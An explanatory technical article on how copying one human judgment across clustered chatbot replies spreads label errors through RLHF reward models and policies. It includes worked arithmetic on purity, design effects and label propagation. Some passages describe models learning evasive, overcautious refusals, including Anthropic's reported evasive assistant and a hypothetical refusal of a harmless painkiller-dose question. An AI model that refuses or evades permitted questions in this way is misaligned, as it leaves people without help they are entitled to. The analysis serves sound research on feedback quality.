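# How errors spread when one human label covers many model behaviors

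## How one judgment becomes many training labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Chatbot developers use it to make language models more helpful and less harmful, and robotics researchers use it for movements that are easy to recognize but hard to specify in a formula. Collecting the judgments is slow. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual requirement for a chatbot at tens of thousands of human labels. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 700 comparisons for teaching a simulated robot to walk forward.

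Group-level feedback is one way to reduce the work of labeling outputs one by one. Software sorts similar outputs into clusters, a person judges each cluster once, and the software copies that judgment to every output in the cluster. This spreads any mistake across the cluster, and it also applies correct judgments to outputs they do not fit.

### From comparisons to a reward model and a policy

In ordinary RLHF, a person sees a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. Comparing replies is easier than grading them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a rater who cannot say whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be confident about which of two is more accurate. A separate model, the reward model, then learns from many such choices to score any reply.

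The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

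where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize a loss, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write in essentially this form:

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

with y⁺ for the reply the person chose and y⁻ for the one the person rejected. The loss falls as chosen replies pull ahead of rejected ones. It contains no term for whether the person chose well.

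The reward model then takes the person's place. The language model that is to be improved, called the policy in this role, writes new replies; the reward model scores them; and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward replies with high scores. A penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as. Zeng and colleagues give the exact optimum of this trade-off:

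new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows that probability grows exponentially with score.

### One cluster from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help reading a partner's private messages, and the developer samples 150 replies. Under the developer's guidelines, the best reply declines openly and says why. A blunt refusal without a reason is worse, and an evasive answer that neither helps nor admits to declining is worse still.

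An embedding model first turns each reply into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar replies lie close together. A clustering algorithm then splits the vectors into two clusters. Cluster A holds 100 gently worded replies, of which 80 are polite refusals that give a reason and 20 are evasive answers. Cluster B holds 50 blunt refusals. The rater looks at a few replies from each cluster and prefers A.

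Software now turns that preference into training data. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) pairs every simulated robot state in one cluster with every state in the other. Applied to A and B, this method turns one click into 100 × 50 = 5,000 labeled comparisons. Kompatscher and colleagues draw only as many pairs as the larger cluster has members, here 100. The reward model trains on these pairs as if a person had judged each one, and is then used to train the policy.

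Copying one judgment to many comparisons saves time. Zhang and colleagues assume that each comparison takes at least three seconds, so 5,000 separate comparisons would take more than four hours. But the copied labels carry far less information than 5,000 separate judgments because they are right or wrong together. Statisticians call this a smaller effective sample size.

One in five of the copied labels is also wrong. The guidelines rank a blunt refusal above an evasive answer, so the 20 × 50 = 1,000 comparisons that put an evasive answer first are wrong. Cluster purity measures this risk. It is the share of members for which the cluster's majority label is correct, which is 0.8 for cluster A. The textbook section *Evaluation of clustering* computes it the same way for a whole clustering. In its example, three clusters hold 17 items, the majority labels are correct for 5, 4 and 3 of them,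 and purity is 12/17, or about 0.71. The section also warns that purity reaches 1 when every item has its own cluster. The rater would then be judging replies one at a time, so a purity figure means little without the cluster sizes.

An algorithm can put evasive answers next to polite refusals because it groups replies by whatever its vectors encode, which may not be what the rater cares about. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the internal directions that a language model associates with 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals on grounds of safety or content policy grouped together, apart from refusals over the model's own limits or over unclear requests. These groups reflect the reason for refusing, so candid and evasive replies might not separate. Written label schemes can also merge candid and evasive replies. The classifier instructions in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*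 (2026) define one class, "indirect refusal," that includes both replies that openly decline to answer before suggesting something else and replies that suggest something else without mentioning the question.

The effect of mixing behaviors under one label depends on the model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) coded the non-compliant replies of 16 models. For the Qwen models, 22 to 34 percent of these replies were only implicitly non-compliant, compared with 10 percent or less for most of the others. A cluster labeled "refusals" would therefore contain a much larger share of implicit non-compliance for Qwen.

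Some replies fit neither description well. A boundary case is an output that lies between clusters, or whose correct label is close to changing. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives real examples from political interviews. In 1992, a politician declined a question outright and then talked about assigning blame, and the classifier mislabeled the extra talk as a partial answer. Another politician, asked about someone's role in Syria, replied only "Whose role?"

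A rater who sees only a few typical members of a cluster will miss the atypical ones. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often a description based on typical members doesn't fit the others. A language model described each of 64 text clusters after reading the texts nearest its center and contrasting texts from neighboring clusters. A judge model then matched held-out texts to the descriptions and chose correctly 56 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent by chance. The descriptions were informative but still failed for nearly half the texts. This estimate is rough because the clusters differed in subject matter rather than quality, and some of the failures may be the judge's.

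### Two older methods with the same structure

Label propagation spreads a few known labels to unlabeled items through a graph of similarities. *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2006) describes the basic version, in which the known labels stay fixed and each unlabeled item repeatedly takes the weighted average of its neighbors' labels until nothing changes. Group-level feedback is a cruder form that applies a label at full strength to everything in a cluster and to nothing outside it. Both rely on the assumption that items in the same cluster have the same label, which Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* calls the cluster assumption.

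Weak supervision means training on imperfect labels that are easy to produce, such as those from rules, models or coarse judgments. In *Snorkel* (2017), a weak supervision system, users write labeling functions, which are short programs that either label an item or abstain. For example, a function might mark every reply containing "I can't help with that" as a refusal. The judgment "every member of cluster A is good" works the same way. When such a rule fails, it tends to fail on a whole type of item. *Constrained Labeling for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Arachie and Huang, 2020) calls coping with misleading correlations among these errors a key challenge of the field.

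### Kinds of error

The 1,000 wrong labels in the example are membership errors. The rater judged cluster A correctly, but that judgment is wrong for the cluster's evasive members. If the rater had preferred the blunt cluster B, that would have been a judgment error. The 4,000 comparisons with polite refusals would be labeled incorrectly, and the 1,000 with evasive answers would be correct by luck. Purer clusters reduce membership errors but make judgment errors worse, because a wrong judgment is then wrong for more of the members.

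Errors can also be random or systematic. A random error is unrelated to the output's content, as when the rater's hand slips. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found something close to this in live feedback on game-playing agents, where nearly identical moments of play received very different ratings. A systematic error depends on a property of the output and recurs whenever that property does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that labelers may prefer a reply because it is longer, or reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Similarly, a rater who responds to a warm tone will repeatedly approve evasive replies that are gently worded.

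The effect on the reward model depends mostly on where the wrong labels fall. Suppose that 20 percent of the comparisons between polite and blunt refusals, scattered at random, have the wrong label. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest where the predicted probability matches the labels, σ(gap) = 0.8. Polite refusals still score higher, by log 4, or about 1.4 points, but clean labels would have given a larger gap. In the cluster example, the wrong labels all fall on the evasive answers. Every comparison between an evasive answer and a blunt refusal favors the evasive answer, so no correct labels offset the error. A reward model that can tell evasive answers from polite refusals will learn the wrong ranking directly, while one that cannot will give evasive answers the score it learned for polite refusals.

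Copying can therefore turn one accidental error into thousands of errors about the same kind of reply. If the rater accidentally mislabels a single pair, thousands of correct labels for similar pairs outweigh the mistake. If the rater makes the same mistake when choosing between clusters A and B, the reward model receives the same 5,000 labels as it would from a rater who consistently dislikes polite explanations. Other clusters can correct the error, but only if they contain similar replies and the rater judges them separately.

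### Three ways an error grows

An error can grow because software copies it to many labels, because the reward model generalizes it to new outputs, or because training rewards the policy for producing more of it.

The number of pairs the software makes limits how many times one judgment can be copied. In the example, one click produces 1,000 wrong labels if the software makes every possible pair, and about 20 if it draws 100 pairs with each member of A appearing once. Making fewer pairs keeps one click from outweighing the rest of the data, but the share of wrong labels is the same in both cases.

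Generalization has no such limit, because a reward model is useful only if it scores replies that nobody has judged. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on a language model's internal activations, using 500 labeled pairs, and then used it to label up to 50,000 more. The clusters of chosen and rejected replies mostly overlapped but had distinct centers. The classifier agreed with the original labels 57 to 62 percent of the time on one standard dataset and about 75 percent on another. Even so, on the noisier dataset, four of five language models did better when trained on the classifier's labels than on the 500 original labels alone, as judged by another model. So a training set can contain many wrong labels and still help, as long as the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones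 among similar items. The evasive answers in cluster A don't meet that condition. A reward model that has learned to score them highly may also favor evasion when someone asks about a safe dose of a common painkiller, a question there is no reason to decline.

The policy can then multiply the error, even if the rater and the clustering stay the same. Suppose evasive answers score 1 point too high and every other score is right. With β = 0.5, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies their odds by exp(2), about 7.4. If they would have made up 13 percent of replies under correct scores, as they did in the original sample, they now make up about 53 percent. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the policy produces almost nothing else.

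Something similar happened at the AI company Anthropic, where people labeled one comparison at a time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many policies at an earlier stage of the project gave the same exaggerated responses to every remotely sensitive question. Crowdworkers had been picking the *more harmful* of two replies, so the models learned what to avoid but very little about what a sophisticated reply would look like. Bai and colleagues later described an assistant that could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation, which they traced to crowdworkers rewarding evasiveness in response to harmful requests. In the evaluations for that later work, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. A systematic error passed from labels to policy here without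 any clustering, so the case cannot show how much worse copied labels would have made it.

Few experiments test group-level feedback directly. Two that do, by Zhang and colleagues and by Kompatscher and colleagues, used simulated control tasks rather than language models. Most of the other evidence is indirect and covers only part of the process. Survey statistics covers the harm from correlated label errors, and the theory of label propagation and weak supervision covers how wrong labels spread among similar items. Experimenters have also corrupted labels on purpose to see what a model learns from them, and have trained policies on rewards known to be wrong. Records of working systems and tests of proposed remedies are closer to practice, but their labels seldom come from one person judging a whole cluster.

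## The arithmetic of shared labels

### How often a copied label is wrong

A judgment error and a membership error cancel out when both affect the same member. Write e for the probability of a judgment error and i for the share of members whose correct label differs from the majority's, which is 1 minus the cluster's purity. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the probability that a member's label is wrong is

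w = e(1 − i) + (1 − e)i.

The first term covers typical members of misjudged clusters, and the second covers atypical members of correctly judged ones. With e = 5 percent and i = 10 percent, the terms are 4.5 and 9.5 percent, so 14 percent of the labels are wrong. A perfect rater would reduce that to 10 percent, and perfect clusters would reduce it to 5 percent.

An error rate of 5 percent is probably optimistic for judgments about chatbot replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that trained labelers agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons. If every comparison has a right answer and labelers err independently, two labelers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so e is about 16 percent. With i still at 10 percent, 23 percent of copied labels would be wrong. These estimates may be too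 high, because some of the disagreement must be a matter of taste and a rater may find two whole groups easier to tell apart than two replies.

The formula also assumes that raters misjudge mixed clusters no more often than pure ones. This is unlikely, but it makes little difference to the result. Suppose half the clusters are pure and the rater misjudges 2 percent of them, while the other half have i = 20 percent and the rater misjudges 8 percent. The average misjudgment rate is still 5 percent and the average i is still 10 percent, and 13.4 percent of the labels are wrong. The figure falls slightly because more of the misjudgments occur in mixed clusters, where they give some members the right label by accident.

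The 14 percent is an average, and no single cluster has that share of wrong labels. In a cluster of 20 with two atypical members, a correct judgment produces 2 wrong labels and a mistaken one produces 18. Many reassuring results about noisy labels assume that each label flips independently. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) studies that case for decision trees, which classify items by splitting them into branches. If a share p of the items in a branch are positive and each label flips with probability η, the observed share becomes (1 − 2η)p + η, which is the formula for w with different letters. The noise shrinks every difference in positive share between branches by the same factor. If η is below 50 percent, a tree with enough data and a common splitting rule therefore makes the same splits as it would with clean labels.

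Copied labels undermine the "enough data" part of this argument. If a branch contains a single cluster, either most of its items get the right label or most get the wrong one, and adding more items to the cluster doesn't change which of these happens.

### Why 1,000 labels can count as 50

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people from the same household, school or clinic. They measure it with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

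ρ = (variance between clusters) / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters).

Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated ρ for 112 characteristics of patients at 73 practices. The median was only 0.0185, because patients at the same practice differ about as much as patients in general do. The highest, 0.288, was for whether a patient's test for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was up to date, which depends partly on the practice's habits.

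The cost of correlation follows from adding up variances. Let each label's error have variance σ². The total error in a cluster of m labels has variance mσ² from the labels themselves, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of labels. Independent errors would have a total variance of mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965:

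design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* points out that a design effect doesn't transfer easily from one study to another, because it depends on both cluster size and ρ. In clusters of 20, the median correlation from the diabetes survey would give a design effect of 1.35, so 1,000 patients would have an effective sample size of 740. With the creatinine correlation, it would be about 155.

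Copying one label to every output in a cluster raises ρ to its maximum of 1, because the labels in that cluster are then all right or all wrong. If 1,000 outputs fall into 50 pure clusters of 20, each with a 5 percent chance of being misjudged, the design effect is 20 and the 1,000 labels count as 50 independent labels. Littenberg and MacLean likewise note that if all the patients in a cluster are identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one of them.

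The expected share of wrong labels is 5 percent whether the rater judges outputs or clusters, but the actual share varies more between datasets when the rater judges clusters. For 1,000 independent labels, the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. For 50 copied judgments, it is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 50), or 3.1 points. With copied judgments, the developer has about an 8 percent chance of getting no wrong labels and about a 10 percent chance that at least a tenth are wrong. The chance of that many errors is less than one in a billion with independent labels.

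For a fixed number of outputs, the standard deviation depends on the number of judgments. Splitting the same 1,000 outputs into 200 clusters of 5 would reduce it to 1.5 points, and merging them into 10 clusters of 100 would raise it to 6.9.

Effective sample size can mislead when there are membership errors. Suppose each member has an independent 10 percent chance of being atypical. The errors within a cluster are then less alike, so ρ falls to about 0.25 and the effective size of the 1,000 labels rises to about 170, even though 14 percent of them are now wrong instead of 5. Effective sample size measures how precisely the labels estimate an average, not how accurate they are. The calculation also assumes that atypical members are unrelated to one another. If evasive answers appear in many clusters and get the wrong label in each, the errors are concentrated on one kind of reply, but a correlation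 measured within clusters won't show this.

Making a cluster larger brings rapidly diminishing returns. The effective number of labels in a cluster, m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), never exceeds 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.25 even a huge cluster counts for fewer than four labels. The same formula applies to automated judgments. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, both measured correlations so high that eight or nine verdicts counted as about two.

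But the drop from 1,000 to 50 overstates the loss from copying labels, because separate judgments of similar outputs aren't independent. A kind of reply that confuses a rater once will probably do so again. Xin makes a related point that measured correlations can come from pooling easy prompts with hard ones. If errors in separate judgments had a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster of 20, 1,000 separate judgments would be worth only about 95 independent ones. Judging each of the 50 clusters once would save 950 judgments and lose the equivalent of about 45 independent ones.

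### Correct comparisons that produce wrong pairs

If two clusters overlap in quality, a rater who correctly prefers cluster A to cluster B will still produce some wrong labels, because some members of B are better than some members of A.

Suppose the true rewards in each cluster follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation s, and that A's mean is higher by d. Draw one member from each. The difference between their rewards is also normal, with mean d and standard deviation s√2, because the variances add. The label is wrong when that difference is negative, which happens with probability

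q = Φ(−d / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. When the means are one standard deviation apart (d = s), 24 percent of the pairs are reversed. At d = 2s the figure is 8 percent, and it drops below 1 percent only when the gap reaches about 3.3s.

Psychologists use the same quantity to describe how far two groups differ. *Probability-of-Superiority SEM (PS-SEM)* credits McGraw and Wong with the version for normally distributed groups, which also allows unequal variances. In their best-known example, a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92 percent of the time. If a rater correctly labeled men the taller group and that label were copied to every man-woman pair, 8 percent of the copied labels would be wrong. *Not normal* explains how to find the share by counting pairs when the groups aren't normally distributed. In the earlier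 example, counting pairs shows that the 20 evasive answers make exactly 20 percent of the comparisons wrong.

A rater who looks at more members of each cluster before choosing is less likely to make a judgment error. If the rater looks at k members of each cluster and prefers the one with the better average, the chance of choosing the wrong cluster is Φ(−(d/s)√(k/2)). At d = s, this falls from 24 percent with one member of each to 8 percent with four and 2 percent with eight. Kompatscher and colleagues also argue that a judge is less likely to put two groups in the wrong order than two single behaviors. But looking at more members doesn't change the share of reversed pairs, which stays at 24 percent when d = s. Judgment errors combine with reversed pairs by the formula for w, with q in place of i. At e = 5 percent, 27 percent of the pairs are wrong when d = s and 12 percent when d = 2s.

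The two replies in a reversed pair tend to be close in quality. At d = s, they differ by 0.8s on average, compared with 1.6s in a correctly ordered pair. Reversals are also spread unevenly across replies. A reply of average quality for cluster A is in the wrong order in 16 percent of its pairs. For a reply two standard deviations below A's average, the figure is 84 percent, and all of those errors make it look better than it is. Errors therefore concentrate on the weakest replies in the preferred cluster, even when the rater and the clustering algorithm have both done well.

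A preference between two groups sometimes doesn't imply any preference between their members. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) gives the example of asking an image generator for a software engineer. A person has no reason to prefer a picture of a woman to a picture of a man, or the reverse, but may well prefer a varied set of pictures to a uniform one. Copying that preference to individual pairs of pictures would create labels that mark one picture as better when neither is. The paper instead treats the judgment as a single comparison between the groups' average scores.

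### What the pairs add up to

Comparing a cluster of m replies with a cluster of n gives m × n pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ranking clusters could yield up to m × n times more information per comparison, though they expect many of the pairs to be similar and uninformative. For a simple reward model, we can calculate exactly what the extra pairs contribute at the start of training.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze a linear reward model, r = θ·φ. Here φ is a list of numbers describing a reply, usually taken from a language model with its last layer removed, and θ is a list of weights to learn. For a pair in which the rater prefers a to b, the Bradley–Terry loss is

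−log σ(θ·(φₐ − φ_b)),

and its gradient with respect to θ is

−σ(−θ·(φₐ − φ_b)) × (φₐ − φ_b).

If training starts from θ = 0, every reply has a score of zero and the first factor is σ(0) = ½ for every pair. Each reply in A appears in n pairs and each reply in B appears in m, so the sum over all pairs is

−½ (n × sum of φ over A − m × sum of φ over B) = −½ mn (mean of φ over A − mean of φ over B).

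Training moves θ against the gradient, in the direction of the difference between the two cluster means, so individual members affect this step only through those means. With clusters of 100 and 50 members, training on all 5,000 pairs produces the same first step as training on 5,000 copies of one comparison between an average member of A and an average member of B.

Pairing replies one-to-one between two clusters of equal size gives the same direction. Each reply now appears once, so the sum is −½ m times the difference in means. Comparing average scores, as in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, also gives this direction, with a weight of 1. At this stage the pairing rule affects only how much one judgment counts.

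A wrong comparison produces a step of the same length as the correct one but in the opposite direction. Under all-pairs copying, it would therefore take 5,000 separately judged pairs with the same average difference to cancel one mistaken click. If the software drew 100 balanced pairs instead, it would take 100.

The weights matter most when clusters differ in size. Suppose 25 comparisons between clusters of 20 and one between clusters of 100 all address the same question. Pairing every member of one cluster with every member of the other gives each small comparison a weight of 400 and the large one a weight of 10,000, so a single mistake in the large one cancels all 25 small ones. Under Kish's formula for unequal weights, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the 26 judgments are equivalent to 3.8 equally weighted ones. One-to-one pairing raises this to 18, and giving each judgment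 the same total weight raises it to 26.

The InstructGPT developers had a similar problem with rankings. Labelers ranked between four and nine replies to a prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. When the developers shuffled these pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that averaging also stops prompts with more replies from dominating the loss. The overlap is much greater in the cluster example, where each blunt refusal appears in 100 pairs, while a reply in an InstructGPT ranking appears in at most eight.

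InstructGPT's labelers had ordered every pair themselves. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if the model's assumptions hold, splitting such rankings into pairs still leads to the right reward model as the number of rankings grows. Treating each ranking as a single observation is more efficient in the long run. The proof doesn't extend to judgments copied across a cluster, because nobody has ordered the individual pairs and some of them are systematically reversed.

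### A wrong lesson from a correct click

The polite, evasive and blunt replies illustrate what a model can learn from a step along the difference in means. Three yes-or-no features describe each reply: whether it gives a reason, whether its wording is gentle, and whether it openly declines. A polite refusal is (1, 1, 1), an evasive answer is (0, 1, 0), and a blunt refusal is (0, 0, 1). The guidelines rank the polite refusal first, the blunt refusal second and the evasive answer last.

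Cluster A is 80 percent polite and 20 percent evasive, so its mean is (0.8, 1, 0.8), where the coordinates are giving a reason, gentle wording and declining openly. Cluster B's mean is (0, 0, 1), so the difference is (0.8, 1, −0.2). After a correct judgment that A is better, the reward model rewards gentle wording more than giving a reason. It also slightly penalizes declining openly, because that is less common in A than in B.

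The table shows the scores after one training step from zero, divided by the step size and the total weight of the pairs, with the constant ½ left out.

| Judgments used | Polite | Blunt | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed cluster A preferred to B (correct) | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| B preferred to mixed cluster A (wrong) | −1.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Polite replies only, preferred to B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
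| Polite over blunt and blunt over evasive, all pairs | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The same two judgments, as many pairs as the larger cluster has members | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The same two judgments, equal weight | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Removing the evasive answers from cluster A makes every copied label correct, but the model still scores evasive answers above blunt refusals. Polite refusals are gentler than blunt ones and also give a reason, and the labels don't show which difference the rater cared about. The model can therefore misrank a reply that was left out of the comparison, even when the cluster's purity is perfect.

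A second judgment, that blunt refusals are better than evasive answers, supplies the missing information. Whether it corrects the ranking at the first training step depends on how the comparisons are weighted. If every pair is used, comparing 80 polite replies with 50 blunt ones gives 4,000 pairs, while comparing the 50 blunt replies with 20 evasive ones gives 1,000, so the first comparison still outweighs the second and the ranking is wrong. With fewer pairs or equal weights, the ranking is right. Further training would eventually correct the all-pairs ranking too, since none of the labels contradict the right order, but a reward model trained for a single pass may stop before then.

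### What the formulas leave out

The gradient result is exact only at the start of training. Once the scores differ, the factor σ(−θ·(φₐ − φ_b)) gives less weight to pairs the model already orders as labeled and more to pairs it orders the other way. The factor is 0.12 when the model's scores agree with the label by 2 points and 0.88 when they disagree by 2 points. If the model has correctly learned from other data to score a mislabeled reply 2 points lower, the wrong label gets about seven times the weight of a correct label on a pair with the same score gap. The choice of pairs also starts to affect the direction of training, in addition to its strength.

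Unanimous copies can also make the model overconfident. If a rater is right 95 percent of the time, the justified gap under the Bradley–Terry model is log 19, or about 2.9 points. But when all the copied labels agree and nothing contradicts them, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond that.

The formulas also don't predict how a real reward model generalizes. Zhu and colleagues keep the features φ fixed to simplify the analysis, whereas InstructGPT's training could change them. A flexible model might learn to separate evasive answers from polite refusals, or it might memorize individual replies. Even in the linear case, the theory limits the error only along directions in which the compared replies differ. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible replies in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average, however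 many comparisons the model is trained on. Even when the labels are correct, the data can cover a reply too poorly for its score to be reliable.

The cause of an error determines whether later judgments can correct it. If three raters judge each cluster independently, each with a 5 percent error rate, a majority vote is wrong only 0.7 percent of the time. If 10 percent of each cluster's members are atypical, voting lowers the share of wrong labels from 14 percent to 10.6 percent, and more votes cannot bring it below 10 percent. If all three raters respond to the same warm tone, voting may not help. Regrouping the outputs between rounds could reduce membership errors. For example, an evasive answer first grouped with polite refusals might next be grouped with other evasive answers and get the right label. That would require new vectors or a different clustering, since the old procedure would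 tend to put the answer back with the refusals.

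## What the theory of label propagation and weak supervision predicts

### How labels spread through a graph

Label propagation, which Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2002, shows how far a wrong label can travel and what stops it.

The algorithm starts by building a similarity graph. Each item becomes a node, and links join items that are close together, such as each item and its nearest neighbors. The link between items i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, which is larger for more similar items. A person labels a few items 1 (good) or 0 (bad). Repeated averaging, with those labels held fixed, then brings every other item to

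fᵢ = (sum over j of wᵢⱼ fⱼ) / (sum over j of wᵢⱼ),

and items that end above 0.5 count as good. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022), in *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, state the same thing as an optimization problem. The final values minimize the sum of wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all links, so a large difference between two strongly linked items is costly.

If the members of a cluster are linked only to one another and a person labels one of them, repeated averaging gives every member that label at full strength. Group-level feedback has the same effect.

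The result is less obvious when clusters are linked. Take a chain of six items in which each link has weight 1, and a person labels item 1 as good (1) and item 6 as bad (0). If the middle items start at 0, the first round of averaging raises item 2 to 0.5, the second raises item 3 to 0.25, and items 2 to 5 eventually settle at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The algorithm therefore puts the boundary between good and bad halfway along the chain, between items 3 and 4. If items 1 to 5 are all good, items 4 and 5 get the wrong label even though both human labels are right.

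The graph causes the error because the link between items 5 and 6 is as strong as any other, even though their correct labels differ. Reducing that link's weight to 0.1 raises item 5's value to 0.71 and puts the boundary in the right place.

| Setting | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal links | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
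| Last link cut to 0.1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Last link cut, item 1 wrongly labeled 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with item 3 correctly labeled 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0 |

A better graph can't correct a wrong human label. If the person wrongly labels item 1 as bad, every item gets the value 0 whatever the weights are, and all five good items end up with the wrong label. A 2003 variant by Dengyong Zhou and colleagues pulls labeled items toward their given labels instead of holding them fixed, so neighbors can overturn a label. It wouldn't help here, because both human labels are 0 and nothing in the chain contradicts the mistake. A second label on the same side does help. If the person also labels item 3 correctly, the mistake reaches no further than item 2, which ends in a tie.

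### An error bound for propagated labels

Pukdee and colleagues bound the error of propagated labels at each distance from the human ones. They also let every unlabeled item start with a rough guess, or prior label, hᵢ, which might come from a rule or another model. The averaging rule becomes

fᵢ = (sum over j of wᵢⱼ fⱼ + μhᵢ) / (sum over j of wᵢⱼ + μ),

where μ sets how much weight the prior label gets. At μ = 0 this is ordinary label propagation, and at very large μ the prior labels decide everything.

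Let Nₖ be the set of items whose nearest human label is k links away, and |Nₖ| the number of items in it. Inₖ is the total weight of the links leading from Nₖ back toward the human labels, and Outₖ is the total weight of those leading farther away. Two ratios then determine the bound:

cₖ = (sₖ + μ|Nₖ|bₖ) / (Inₖ + μ|Nₖ|) and γₖ = Outₖ / (Inₖ + μ|Nₖ|).

Here sₖ is the total weight of links from Nₖ that join items with different correct labels, and bₖ is the average error of the prior labels in Nₖ. The average error at distance k is at most a constant times d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ, where

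dₖ = cₖ + γₖcₖ₊₁ + γₖγₖ₊₁cₖ₊₂ + …,

continuing to the farthest items that a chain of links can reach.

The bound depends on graph quality through sₖ, which is zero when links only join items with the same correct label, and γₖ, which is small when items have stronger links toward the human labels than away from them. It depends on the quality of the prior labels through bₖ. It also depends on which items the person labels, unlike an older bound based on the graph's eigenvalues, which gives the same guarantee wherever the labeled items are.

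For the chain with equal links, s₁ = 1, In₁ = 2 and every other cₖ is zero, so the bound is 0.5 at both distances. The values of items 2 and 5 differ from the correct labels by 0.2 and 0.8, and those of items 3 and 4 by 0.4 and 0.6, so the average error is also 0.5 at both distances. Weakening the last link lowers the bound to 0.09 and the actual error to 0.18. The constant in the bound, about 2 here, accounts for the difference.

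A copied cluster label can serve as the prior. Suppose a rater judges the four middle items as a group, the links are equal and μ = 1. If the rater correctly calls the group good, the values become 0.98, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.62, and all four items get the right label without any change to the graph. If the rater wrongly calls it bad, the values become 0.38, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02. All four items are then wrong, even item 2, which is next to an item that a human labeled correctly, whereas propagation without the copied label got only two wrong.

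The proof assumes that the fixed human labels have no error, which group-level feedback cannot guarantee. Keeping the label error in the derivation adds it to the bound at every distance, so items far from a mistake are not protected. When item 1 in the equal-link chain has the wrong label, half of the human labels are wrong, the bound rises from 0.5 to 1, and the actual error is also 1.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested the method on standard datasets with 100 human labels each. Without prior labels, propagation reached only 12 percent of the training items in a YouTube dataset, 9 percent in a text-message dataset and 2 percent in a biomedical one. With prior labels from hand-written rules, it reached between half and nine-tenths of the items. On the YouTube data, the resulting training labels were up to 90 percent accurate, compared with 76 percent for the combined rules alone. On the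 text messages, the gain was less than one percentage point. Ordinary propagation leaves an item unlabeled if no chain of links connects it to a human label, whereas cluster copying labels every member, including uncertain ones.

### How several sources can repeat one mistake

Label propagation relies on a few trusted labels, whereas weak supervision combines many that nobody fully trusts. For a single chatbot reply, a developer might have a label copied from its cluster, the output of a keyword rule and a language model's verdict. *Learning from Weak Labelers as Constraints* (Agrawal, Pukdee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach, in which a statistical model treats the correct label as hidden and infers it from the sources' votes. Snorkel, for example, assumes that the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the correct label, a mistake by one source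 doesn't change the probability that another is also mistaken.

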